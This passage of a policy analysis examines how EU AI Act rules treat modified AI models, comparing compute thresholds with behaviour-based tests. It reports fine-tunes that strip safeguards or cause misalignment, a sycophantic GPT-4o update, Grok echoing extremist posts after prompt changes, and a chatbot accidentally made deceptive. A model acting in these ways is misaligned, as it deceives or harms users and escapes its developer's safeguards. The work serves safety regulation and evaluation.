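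Other attempts at repair have had mixed results. Rao and colleagues seemed at first to realign their model with about 40 examples, after which it resisted further bad training. This was largely because the good answers in their data were longer than the bad ones, and once they matched the lengths, they could misalign the repaired model again. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports only partial recovery in a model that also processes images.

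There are good reasons to be careful about basing regulation on these experiments. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues that many studies of misalignment need stronger evidence before they can guide deployment or regulation, because their concepts are often vague and their data sets unreliable. This criticism applies most strongly to claims about how common or severe the effect is. It does less to defend the one-third test, which assumes that a modification far below the threshold rarely matters, because a few well-controlled counterexamples are enough to show that a modification using little compute can change behaviour substantially.

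No study here gives the share of real modifications that cause such a change. Domingues and colleagues tested 104 combinations of model and data set, all using data chosen to cause misalignment, so their results cannot show how often companies use similar data. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) comes closer by evaluating 14 models that people had already published on Hugging Face, a website for sharing open models. These models come from two small model families and have 1 to 2 billion parameters. They are not a random sample, because the selection favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones. Private fine-tunes, including those that companies make through an API, are even harder to study because outsiders cannot download them.

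## Capability gains from post-training, tools and computation at answer time

The harmful fine-tunes described so far mainly changed how models tended to behave. Developers can also make a model more capable using a small share of its original training compute, or with no further training. The European Commission's test for outside modifiers expressly covers capabilities, so these gains challenge its one-third figure more directly.

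### From DeepSeek-V3 to R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and its R1 model a month later. R1 is built on the same pre-trained weights as V3, but it is a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek has published the chip time used to train both models, which few developers do.

DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to its pre-trained model, V3-Base. For each problem in mathematics, programming or logic, the model produced 16 answers and a program checked them. This produced R1-Zero, an experimental model that reasoned well but gave answers that mixed languages and were hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base and trained it on a few thousand readable examples. It then alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples.

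The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2,788,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips for V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives 147,000 hours for the later work: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning data.

147,000 / 2,788,000 ≈ 5.3%

The same paper compares the two models' scores:

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
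| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 86.1% | 83.3% |
| C-SimpleQA (factual questions in Chinese) | 68.0% | 63.7% |

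Two scores fell, and the largest gains were in mathematics and programming contests, where a program can easily check the answer. Software repair improved less, which DeepSeek attributes to doing little reinforcement learning on such tasks.

DeepSeek trained the final version of V3 partly on output from an earlier model in the R1 series, so V3's scores already include some of the benefit. R1-Zero offers a better comparison because it was trained directly from V3-Base. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in a single run that took 3.8% as many GPU hours as V3's pre-training. However, the starting score may understate V3-Base's ability, since the model had not yet learned to follow instructions.

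DeepSeek acknowledges that users could still trick R1 into giving dangerous instructions, and that the model's better reasoning made those instructions more practical.

An outside company could have done the same amount of training on V3 six times before reaching the one-third threshold. When DeepSeek does the training itself, V3 and R1 count as one model under the lifecycle rule because they share a pre-training run. Neither model's training compute comes close to 10²⁵ FLOP, so the EU would not presume systemic risk, and DeepSeek would not need a Model Report under the Code of Practice. The state laws would not cover either model.

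### Why chip hours only approximate compute

A chip usually performs fewer operations in an hour of reinforcement learning than in an hour of pre-training. Pre-training processes many tokens in parallel, but in reinforcement learning the model also has to generate answers one token at a time, which leaves much of the chip's capacity idle.

DeepSeek's published settings allow a rough check for R1-Zero. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each. The maximum length was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 afterwards. If every answer had reached its limit, the total would have been

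(8,200 × 512 × 32,768) + (2,200 × 512 × 65,536) ≈ 2.1 × 10¹¹ tokens.

The usual count is two operations per parameter to generate a token and six to train on it. By the accounting in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), comparing the token with a reference copy of the model takes another two. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the run took at most about

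10 × (37 × 10⁹) × (2.1 × 10¹¹) ≈ 7.8 × 10²² FLOP.

V3's pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. R1-Zero's training took about 2.4% of that, compared with 3.8% when measured in GPU-hours. Most answers were probably shorter than the length limit, which would lower the 2.4% figure, although the formula omits the extra computation needed to process very long texts. The Commission's guidelines leave unclear whether only the weight updates count. If so, the figure is 1.4%.

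Before DeepSeek published its hours, *How far can reasoning models scale*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, put R1's reinforcement learning at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of V3's pre-training, assuming the model generated about 2 trillion tokens. That is almost ten times the maximum for R1-Zero, DeepSeek's longest run. Even a careful outsider can therefore be wrong about another company's post-training compute by far more than the 30% margin the Commission allows.

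It can also be unclear which hours to include. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports four runs of one fine-tuning stage for an open model, each at a different setting and using 256 chips for 36 hours. If a developer kept only one of four such runs, the other three might count as exploratory research, which the Commission excludes. It is similarly unclear whether to include R1-Zero, whose output may have helped to train R1. Without R1-Zero, the new work comes to 46,000 hours, or 1.7% of V3's total.

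None of these corrections takes R1 near one third.

### The growth of reinforcement learning

In early 2025, some reasoning models used even smaller shares than R1. The essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates that the first generation took only about 1.01 times as much compute to train as the models they started from. OpenAI then said it had used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for its predecessor, o1. Epoch AI thinks this almost certainly refers to reinforcement learning. If o1's share had been 5%, like R1's, o3's would have been about 50%, well above one third. OpenAI has not published the share for either model.

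More recent research suggests that a large share can be efficient. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a formula to small models to find the best way of dividing a fixed compute budget. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% of the total for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. The one-third test compares the modification with the original training, so these shares need converting:

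0.20 / 0.80 = 25%, and 0.28 / 0.72 ≈ 39%

The second is above one third. These models are thousands of times smaller than frontier models, so the exact percentages may not hold at that scale.

Cursor, which makes programming software, has modified another company's model much more extensively. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how Cursor continued pre-training Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a data mix that emphasised code, then added large-scale reinforcement learning. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports a Cursor vice president saying that about a quarter of the final model's training compute came from the Kimi base. For the next version, BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a company chart that attributes 85% to Cursor.

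| Model | Later training as a share of earlier training | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft, 2025) | Under 0.01% | Reinforcement learning only |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia, 2025) | Under 1% | Reinforcement learning only |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | About 5% | All new work, in chip hours |
| Composer 2 (Cursor, 2026) | About 300% | Continued pre-training and reinforcement learning |
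| Composer 2.5 (Cursor, 2026) | About 570% | All of Cursor's training |

If Cursor's figures are right, Composer 2 used about nine times as much compute as the one-third threshold requires, so it appears to be one of the few modifications that meet the Commission's criterion. Cursor might still argue that a programming model is not general-purpose.

Total training compute could matter more than the ratio. If the Kimi base provided a quarter of the compute, the finished model passes 10²⁵ FLOP once the base exceeds 2.5 × 10²⁴. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, so training the base on 13 trillion tokens, fewer than DeepSeek used for V3, would reach that level. Cursor would then have to notify the Commission and assess systemic risk.

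The test also does not by itself reveal such a case. According to Particle.news, Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, and its use of Kimi became public after a developer noticed an identifier in the software's responses. A co-founder acknowledged the omission.

Under the EU's lifecycle rule, none of these percentages would turn a developer's own update into a new model.

### A thousand examples

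In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed that a very small amount of post-training can also be useful. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning, chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality. They also controlled how long the model reasoned before answering. The resulting model beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, by up to 27% on competition mathematics.

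If each example contained 10,000 tokens and the researchers went through the set five times, they would have trained the model on 50 million tokens. If the original model's developer used 15 trillion tokens, as assumed earlier for a smaller Qwen model, 50 million is 1/100,000 of the one-third threshold.

The small number is slightly misleading because stronger models wrote the reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the first version used examples from Google's Gemini and the second used ones from DeepSeek-R1. As with other distillation, training these stronger models does not count toward the threshold.

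Some researchers think such training mostly draws out abilities the model already has. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the result this way. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the original models could already produce the lines of reasoning that appeared after reinforcement learning. It also found that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed during this training, while distillation could add new patterns of reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the claim about reinforcement learning, at least for training that follows a curriculum.

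Whether this objection matters for documentation depends on the task. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts before training and in most attempts afterwards. A chemist who cannot tell which answer is right gains a useful new ability. Someone trying to break into a computer gains less, because they can see whether each attempt worked and could have had the older model try 200 times. When success is this easy to check, the developer's original safety report should already cover what the model could achieve with repeated attempts or a little more training.

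### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how capable an attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-resourced attacker might. The biology version could also browse the web.

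Both versions performed worse than o3, which was below the "High" capability level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for these risks. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have raised biological capabilities marginally but did not substantially advance the frontier. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests of the larger model and concluded that it did not reach "High" in either area, even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's best training methods. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

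This study is some of the best evidence for a high threshold for outside modifications, because skilled, deliberate training did not raise the model's capabilities to the level that OpenAI treats as dangerous. It also shows that an original developer can assess modifications in advance, which the Commission's reasoning seems to require for any change below one third.

But the result applies to one model, and OpenAI had an interest in releasing it. The study also dates from 2025, and anyone who downloaded the weights can apply methods and tools developed since. A developer that repeated the study with a more capable model might find that fine-tuning did cross the threshold, and it couldn't have predicted this from the amount of compute.

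### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers had looked for a way to compare such improvements before reasoning models existed. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, asked how much extra training would have produced the same benefit. They calculated this "compute-equivalent gain" in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C.
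2. Measure its performance again with the improvement, such as a new tool or a fine-tune.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that training would have needed to reach the higher score without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In one example, a model with 6 billion parameters generated 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a fine-tuned copy chose the best. Together, they outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The gain was therefore equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute, while the fine-tuning used about 0.05% of the original training compute.

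Most of the improvements in the study had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A modifier at the one-third threshold raises total compute by a factor of only 1.33, while a gain of 5 is equivalent to adding four times the original compute, or twelve times the threshold.

The comparison is rough, partly because Davidson and colleagues took their data from other researchers' papers, and those researchers may have chosen tests that favoured their own methods. Many improvements helped with only one kind of task, while more pre-training tends to help with most of them. A high figure can also mean that extra pre-training hardly improves the score on the test used. For one mathematics benchmark, a simple extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million, which Davidson and colleagues considered implausible. They had more confidence in the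 overall pattern than in any single estimate.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* later applied the measure to OpenAI's and Anthropic's reasoning models. Its central estimate was a gain of about 10, with a range of 1 to 100, for probably less than 20% more training compute. For Anthropic's models, roughly half of the improvement came from the training and half from letting the trained model reason for longer. Because the two effects multiply, each would account for a factor of about 3 in a total gain of 10.

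### Gains that need no training

The second half of that improvement requires no additional training compute. Muennighoff and colleagues raised their model's AIME score from 50% to 57% just by making it continue when it would otherwise have stopped. DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer each problem several times and took the most common answer, which raised its score from 77.9% to 86.7%.

Agent software, which lets a model plan, run code, store notes and learn from failed attempts, can have a larger effect. Davidson and colleagues describe a system in which GPT-3.5 with agent software outperformed the much more expensive GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a programming test. The system needed about 80 times as much computation per problem. That may be too expensive for a company with millions of users, but it could cost very little for one person with one dangerous task.

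Tools can also let a model do things that text training alone would not allow. Researchers connected GPT-4 to the web and to laboratory robots, and the system planned and ran chemical experiments. A test of the model alone would not have measured this ability.

The one-third test cannot cover any of these changes, and the state laws may not either. The Code of Practice names new tools and longer reasoning as possible reasons to update a Model Report. But the duty to update it falls on the signatory that provides the model, and that signatory may not know what its customers have built.

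Davidson and colleagues concluded that developers should test models with the best available enhancements and treat the result as a lower bound. They also suggested a safety buffer, so that protections begin before a model becomes dangerously capable. The buffer would make a safety document last longer if the developer estimated future improvements well.

### How instructions changed Grok

A system prompt can change a model's behaviour within minutes, as two incidents with xAI's chatbot Grok showed in 2025. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to users' posts about unrelated subjects on the social network X. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation early on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent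 employees from changing them without review, and monitor the bot around the clock.

On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. In an apology on 12 July, xAI blamed an update to software that fed instructions to the bot, not the underlying language model. It said the update had accidentally restored old instructions telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. Grok then echoed extremist posts during the roughly 16 hours the update was active.

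Outsiders cannot fully check this explanation. xAI had published its prompts since May, and for about two days they included a new line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on 8 July, but its apology focused on the restored instructions, which were not in the published prompt, so it is hard to tell how much the new line and the restored instructions each contributed.

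According to xAI, neither incident involved training, so a log of weight changes would not have shown either one. The July change was also over before most documentation duties could have produced a report. xAI's promise to publish its prompts let outsiders examine instructions within hours, but only those it actually published.

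## Measuring the change itself: proposed alternatives to a compute threshold

Fine-tuning, new tools and rewritten instructions can change a model considerably while adding little or nothing to its training compute. Researchers have therefore proposed tests that measure the change directly or assess the harm it could cause. These tests come closer to what regulators care about, but they take more work, and some produce no result until the company has finished the modification.

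### The case for compute

Compute has practical advantages that any replacement has to match. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an analysis of how laws could identify the most advanced models, notes that developers can estimate training compute before a run begins and that regulators can verify it. Compute is also difficult to manipulate. A firm that plans to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens can work out in minutes that it is far below the one-third threshold. It needs no tests and probably no lawyer, which matters most to small firms.

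*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) suggests that a criterion for regulating modifiers should be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, hard to game, and not too inclusive. Compute is easy to measure, and a high threshold covers few companies. The paper considers compute somewhat open to gaming, since a company can stop just short of the threshold or restructure its training to use less. Compute is weaker as a proxy for risk, because a threshold misses a small fine-tune that removes a model's safeguards.

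*Legal Considerations* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that rules built on several layers of proxies tend to drift from their purpose. For modifications, compute is a weak proxy even for capability. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, but that relationship concerns total training compute and is little help in predicting the effect of the last 1%, which can be used to train a model to solve competition mathematics problems, refuse requests politely or write insecure code.

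Compute thresholds also become outdated, because better training methods produce the same capability with less compute. The May 2024 version of SB 1047, a California bill that was eventually vetoed, addressed this by also covering any model that its developer could reasonably expect to match one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Lawmakers later replaced that clause with a minimum training cost.

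A similar rule for modifications could use the compute-equivalent gain described in the previous section. But most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues studied far exceeded the effect of one third more training, so a threshold at that level would cover nearly all of them. Williams and colleagues add that the gain is hard to measure and interpret, and that a company learns it only after making the modification.

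### Comparing capability profiles

The most detailed proposal for measuring change is *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), which outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. It proposes comparing the behaviour of the original and modified versions, and treating a large enough difference as at least one criterion for a new model. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

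Their preferred method has four steps:

1. Test both versions on tasks that researchers have rated for difficulty.
2. Estimate from the results what level of difficulty each version can handle in four broad cognitive domains.
3. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of levels.
4. Compare the total with a threshold.

If the original's levels are o₁ to o₄ and the altered model's are a₁ to a₄, the distance between them is

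d = |o₁ − a₁| + |o₂ − a₂| + |o₃ − a₃| + |o₄ − a₄|

A regulator could instead use only the largest of the four differences. The table shows why the authors prefer the sum, using a hypothetical company that improves one capability at a time.

| Version | Profile | Sum of differences from the original | Largest single difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0, 3.0, 2.0, 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| March | 3.5, 3.0, 2.0, 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
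| June | 3.5, 3.5, 2.0, 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| September | 3.5, 3.5, 2.5, 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| December | 3.5, 3.5, 2.5, 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The largest difference has not changed since March, but the sum of the differences keeps growing. As long as no update reverses an earlier one, the distances between successive versions add up to the distance from the original. Using the sum would help with repeated small modifications, which the Commission's guidelines do not address.

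One weakness of the sum is that it treats losses like gains. A compressed copy that became worse by 0.5 in each of the four domains would score 2.0, the same as the December version. A customer would want to know about either change, but only the December version is likely to be more dangerous.

Broad domains also obscure narrow improvements. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this and say the method is suitable only if regulators want to disregard improvements on a few specific tasks. Fine-tuning a model on chemistry could therefore make toxins easier to design while leaving its profile almost unchanged.

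### Comparing answers one by one

Their other method looks for narrower changes by giving both versions the same multiple-choice questions and measuring how often they agree. It uses a measure called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, from Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. The adjustment is necessary because two accurate models agree often even if they have nothing else in common:

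κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than two independent models of the same accuracy would show.

Suppose both versions answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions. They would both be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and would pick the same one of the three wrong answers a third of that time. The expected agreement is

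0.64 + 0.04 / 3 ≈ 0.653

Now suppose that, out of 100 questions, both versions are right on 75, give the same wrong answer on 15 and disagree on 10. The observed agreement is 0.90, so

κ = (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.71

If both versions were 95% accurate, the expected agreement would be about 0.903. The same observed agreement of 0.90 would then give a κ slightly below zero, because the two versions would share none of their mistakes.

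The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so even an unchanged model can score low when compared with itself. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 80% on every question and divides the rest equally among the other three. Its observed agreement with itself is 0.8² + 3 × (0.2/3)² ≈ 0.653, which equals the expected agreement, so its κ is 0. Real models would rarely score this low because they are surer of some answers than others, but a regulator would still need to know the original model's score against itself before interpreting the modified version's score.

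A simpler version of CAPA counts only each model's final answer, which avoids the problem and also suits companies that use a model through an API and cannot see its probabilities. However, Goel and colleagues found that it predicted later behaviour less well. They also studied behaviour quite different from safety, showing, for example, that a model grading other models' answers favours those similar to itself.

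CAPA and the profile distance can give opposite results. A fine-tuned model might still answer 80% of questions correctly at every level of difficulty but get different ones right, so κ would fall while the profile stayed the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because breadth defines a general-purpose model, and a question-by-question comparison would need an impractically large set of benchmarks to cover that breadth. The same profiles could also show whether a model is general-purpose, using a method from a companion study.

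The paper sets no threshold for either method. It treats that as a policy choice that should draw on data about how many modified models each possible threshold would cover. A company could therefore calculate a modified model's distance from the original today, but could not tell whether it counted as a new model.

### Measuring tendencies

The profile records what a model can do. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, and hence its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave profiling propensities to future work. Fine-tuning that removed a model's caution without reducing its capabilities could therefore register as almost no change. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 might also have registered as little change, since OpenAI's own capability tests had looked good.

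*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) offers a possible way to fill this gap by adapting the statistics of educational testing to propensities. A model with more of a capability normally gives more correct answers, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. One of the paper's sample questions offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a model that is too cautious or too risk-seeking will miss the best option.

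*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026) builds a test set on this method. Each question has a range on a scale from −3 to +3, and a model that falls within that range should respond as desired. Researchers use system prompts to move the model along the scale, score its responses and estimate where it normally sits. One of the tendencies measured, ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about), affected results on benchmarks where half the questions have no answer in the accompanying text.

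If a fine-tune moved a model from 0 to +1.8 on that scale, a regulator could add the 1.8 to the profile distance as a fifth difference. But a single score per tendency, averaged over ordinary questions, would probably miss the kind of misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found only in certain contexts.

### Predicting change from how a company made it

Pacchiardi and colleagues also ask whether regulators could avoid most of this testing by finding a measure of the modification that reliably predicts its effect. Compute is one candidate. Others are cost, the amount and variety of data, the number of parameters changed and, for quantisation, the number of digits removed. They propose an experiment for each common technique:

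1. Choose the measures that describe the technique.
2. Design modifications that vary those measures systematically.
3. Apply them to several models.
4. Measure how far each model's capability profile moves.
5. If some measure predicts the movement well enough, set a threshold for it that corresponds to the threshold for the profile.

In one proposed experiment, researchers would compress three older language models to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and measure how much each profile changed. Repeating the experiment with fine-tuning instead of compression could show whether one third of the original compute corresponds to any particular change in capability.

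According to the paper, the answer probably depends on the technique, because a small adapter costs less to train than a full set of weights, and on the aim of the modification, because adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them.

The experiments with secure and insecure code give reason to doubt that any measure of quantity will predict changes in propensities. A useful predictor would have to describe the content of the training data. Domingues and colleagues measured behaviour directly across 104 combinations of model and data set, which suggests how such a predictor could be tested.

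Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for calculating in advance the maximum change that a given amount of fine-tuning could make to a model, and they doubt that one will appear soon. This is a problem for the Commission's reasoning, which implies that an original provider can foresee modifications below the one-third threshold.

### Compute plus a scan for consequences

Hacker and Holweg, in a journal article published online in December 2025, keep the compute threshold but do not let a company rely on it alone. Hacker is a law professor and Holweg a professor of operations management at Oxford. Their test, "compute and consequence scanning", works as follows:

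1. The modifier calculates its compute. If it has used more than a third of the original's, it normally becomes a provider.
2. Whatever the result, it examines who could suffer harm from the modification, and how.
3. If this scan reveals a major new or increased risk, the modifier becomes a provider even if it used almost no compute.

The scan comes from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by their severity, their likely frequency and how easily someone would notice them. Any significant change in a risk relevant to the AI Act would trigger the ordinary duties, but the heavier duties would apply only if the change concerned systemic risk. Hacker and Holweg accept that one third is a high threshold, but consider it justifiable if a scan always accompanies it.

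Their examples show how the scan distinguishes between modifications that use similar amounts of compute. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would not make the company a provider, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear regulator probably would. Fine-tuning on machinery data is usually harmless, but fine-tuning on news reports could lead the model to accuse real people of crimes, so the company would become a provider. A system prompt that told the model to produce hate speech could also make the company a provider.

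The scan is designed to leave some dangerous cases to other laws. Suppose a factory's AI assistant draws on outdated maintenance manuals and a worker is injured. Hacker and Holweg argue that model evaluations might not detect the problem, since the model would repeat its source accurately. They would leave the case to liability law, which already gives the company a reason to check its manuals.

Their standard for a substantial change in risk is less clear. They say that a substantial increase in at least one relevant risk is enough, but they also treat a modification as insubstantial if it reduces several risks and increases only one, provided that the reduced risks matter most for the model's purpose. A fine-tune might make a customer-service chatbot more accurate and less biased, but much more willing to explain how to make a poison. The two standards conflict in this case, and for safety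 the first should prevail, making the modification substantial.

A scan also depends on what the company knows. A firm that realised its data contained insecure code might read about emergent misalignment and run some tests, but one that had collected the same code by accident would probably report that it had fine-tuned a programming assistant on programming examples, and find no major risk.

Hacker and Holweg would also replace the all-or-nothing consequences of becoming a provider with graduated duties. After a substantial modification, a company would evaluate the risks before release, in proportion to the change. After a minor one, it would only carry out and document the scan. Small firms could use templates. They recommend that the Commission settle these rules in a binding legal act, perhaps after an amendment to the AI Act. They also argue that anyone who becomes a new provider should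 count as a manufacturer under the EU's revised product liability rules, so the classification would affect liability as well as documentation.

### Relying on the original developer

Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, consider whether the law should regulate modifiers at all. They compare three options: duties for modifiers, duties for the original developer to limit the risk from modifications, and no new regulation beyond voluntary guidance or clearer liability law. They recommend issuing guidance now and including the second option's duties in any regulation of original developers. They would add duties for modifiers only if evidence showed a need.

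An original developer could do several things before and after release:

- fine-tune its own model to find out which modifications would make it dangerous
- leave a safety margin for likely modifications when it decides whether the model is safe enough
- monitor fine-tuning through its API and withdraw access if a customer removes safeguards
- check customers' identities before allowing extensive fine-tuning
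- refuse modifications above a limit, for instance 10% of the original compute, or require extra checks
- tell customers which modifications are likely to raise risk

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, took a similar approach. *Legal Considerations* notes that the order's definition of a powerful model included models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities, so the original developer had to consider what a simple fine-tune would do.

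This approach gives the work to a few well-funded companies that know their models best. But many of the measures are impractical once a developer has published the weights, and no developer can predict every modification. Heavy duties might also lead developers to forbid useful fine-tuning or keep their customers' conversations for longer. If the law regulated only original developers, a company could set up a subsidiary to make modifications that the company was not allowed to make itself.

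For the modifiers that remain a concern, Williams and colleagues outline a filter that applies only if the original model is regulated. A modifier is then covered if it has knowingly altered the safeguards significantly, or has other reasons to believe that the modification could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons include a warning from the original developer, a large gain on tasks relevant to dangerous fields, and heavy use of compute. A covered company would register with the authorities and show that it had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level, or that it had dealt with the increase.

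They suggest starting with a compute figure as high as 10% of the threshold that brings original models under regulation. With the EU's threshold for systemic risk, that would be 10²⁴ FLOP. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the one-third test requires about 170 times as much.

The filter would probably cover a chemistry fine-tune that made a regulated model much better at designing toxins, regardless of compute. It would not cover a company that accidentally made a chatbot deceptive, if the chatbot still refused harmful requests and had gained no dangerous skill. The company would not have knowingly altered any safeguards and would have no reason to suspect a problem.

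### Agreeing on changes in advance and describing them afterwards

Several proposals from 2026 focus more on keeping a modified model's documents accurate than on whether the model is new. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (October 2026) points out that a company that retrains its model every month may get somewhat different behaviour each time. A test of one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) does not describe the next. The paper proposes a "recipe card" that documents the training procedure and how often the resulting models fail.

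This requires many training runs. If 20 runs of the same recipe all pass a safety test, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Few companies could afford hundreds of runs for a large model, although many could for a small adapter.

US medical device regulation offers a precedent. The Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The manufacturer can then retrain its software without a new application if it follows the plan and the result meets preset criteria. The agency's non-binding guidance recommends that manufacturers record any version that fails the criteria and not use it. Like the EU exemption for changes planned in advance, this approach suits a product with a narrow purpose, such as a hiring tool. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model because nobody can list all the criteria that matter.

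For high-risk systems that act as agents, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (April 2026) recommends keeping dated records of an agent's tools, memory and rules, monitoring its behaviour continuously, and reassessing it when the behaviour drifts past a set limit. These records would cover changes that Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude from their comparison because they regard prompts, tools and agent software as parts of the surrounding system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (March 2026) argues that the boundary between model and system is unclear, which adds to the uncertainty about which modifications make someone a provider.

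*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (February 2026) proposes a standard report on how and why an update altered a model's behaviour. In its sample report, fine-tuning reduced the rate at which a model recommended urgent medical care from 29.0% to 10.8%. Researchers linked the drop to one layer of the model. Intervening in that layer raised the rate to 22.6%, reversing about two thirds of the drop.

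The sample report presents these figures as evidence for deciding whether the update was a substantial modification under the AI Act, and for use in a transparency report under California's SB 53. It does not decide the legal question, because the AI Act sets no numerical limit. Even so, a reader would learn far more from it than from separate descriptions of the old and new versions.

### Cost, noise and gaming

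Each test requires different information, which affects who can carry it out.

| Test | What the company needs | When it knows the result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The compute of the original and of the modification | Before training |
| Profile distance | Both versions and a set of rated tasks | After training |
| CAPA | Both versions and multiple-choice questions | After training |
| Consequence scan | Knowledge of the data and likely uses | Before training, but tests may change it |
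| Williams and colleagues' filter | Knowledge of the safeguards, the developer's warnings and any gain in dangerous skills | Partly before training |

Pacchiardi and colleagues expect direct measurement to be "moderately burdensome". Staff time costs more than computing power, especially if experts have to judge whether an answer about biology is dangerous. If a company gives both versions of an 8-billion-parameter model 10,000 questions and each answer takes 2,000 tokens, the test uses about 6.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. That is roughly an eighth of the compute needed to fine-tune the model on 100 million tokens. A short automated test for every modified model, with expert review only after a worrying result, would spare small firms most of the staff cost.

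Measurement noise makes any threshold harder to apply. In the CAPA example, the two versions were equally accurate but disagreed on 10% of the questions. With only 100 questions, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 3.2 percentage points, so a six-point gain could be due to chance. With 10,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.3 points.

Another problem with the profile distance is that absolute differences never cancel out. If each of the four levels has a standard error of 0.1, testing the same unmodified model twice gives an average distance of about 0.45. With a threshold near that figure, many unchanged models would count as new.

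The choice of questions also matters, particularly for CAPA. General benchmarks can dilute a dangerous change in one field, while a benchmark for that field does not measure changes in others. If regulators published the questions, a modifier could train its model on the original model's answers. The modified version would then agree with the original on the test but could behave quite differently elsewhere. Regulators could keep some questions secret and change them regularly, but then a company could not reliably calculate its result in advance, as it can with compute.

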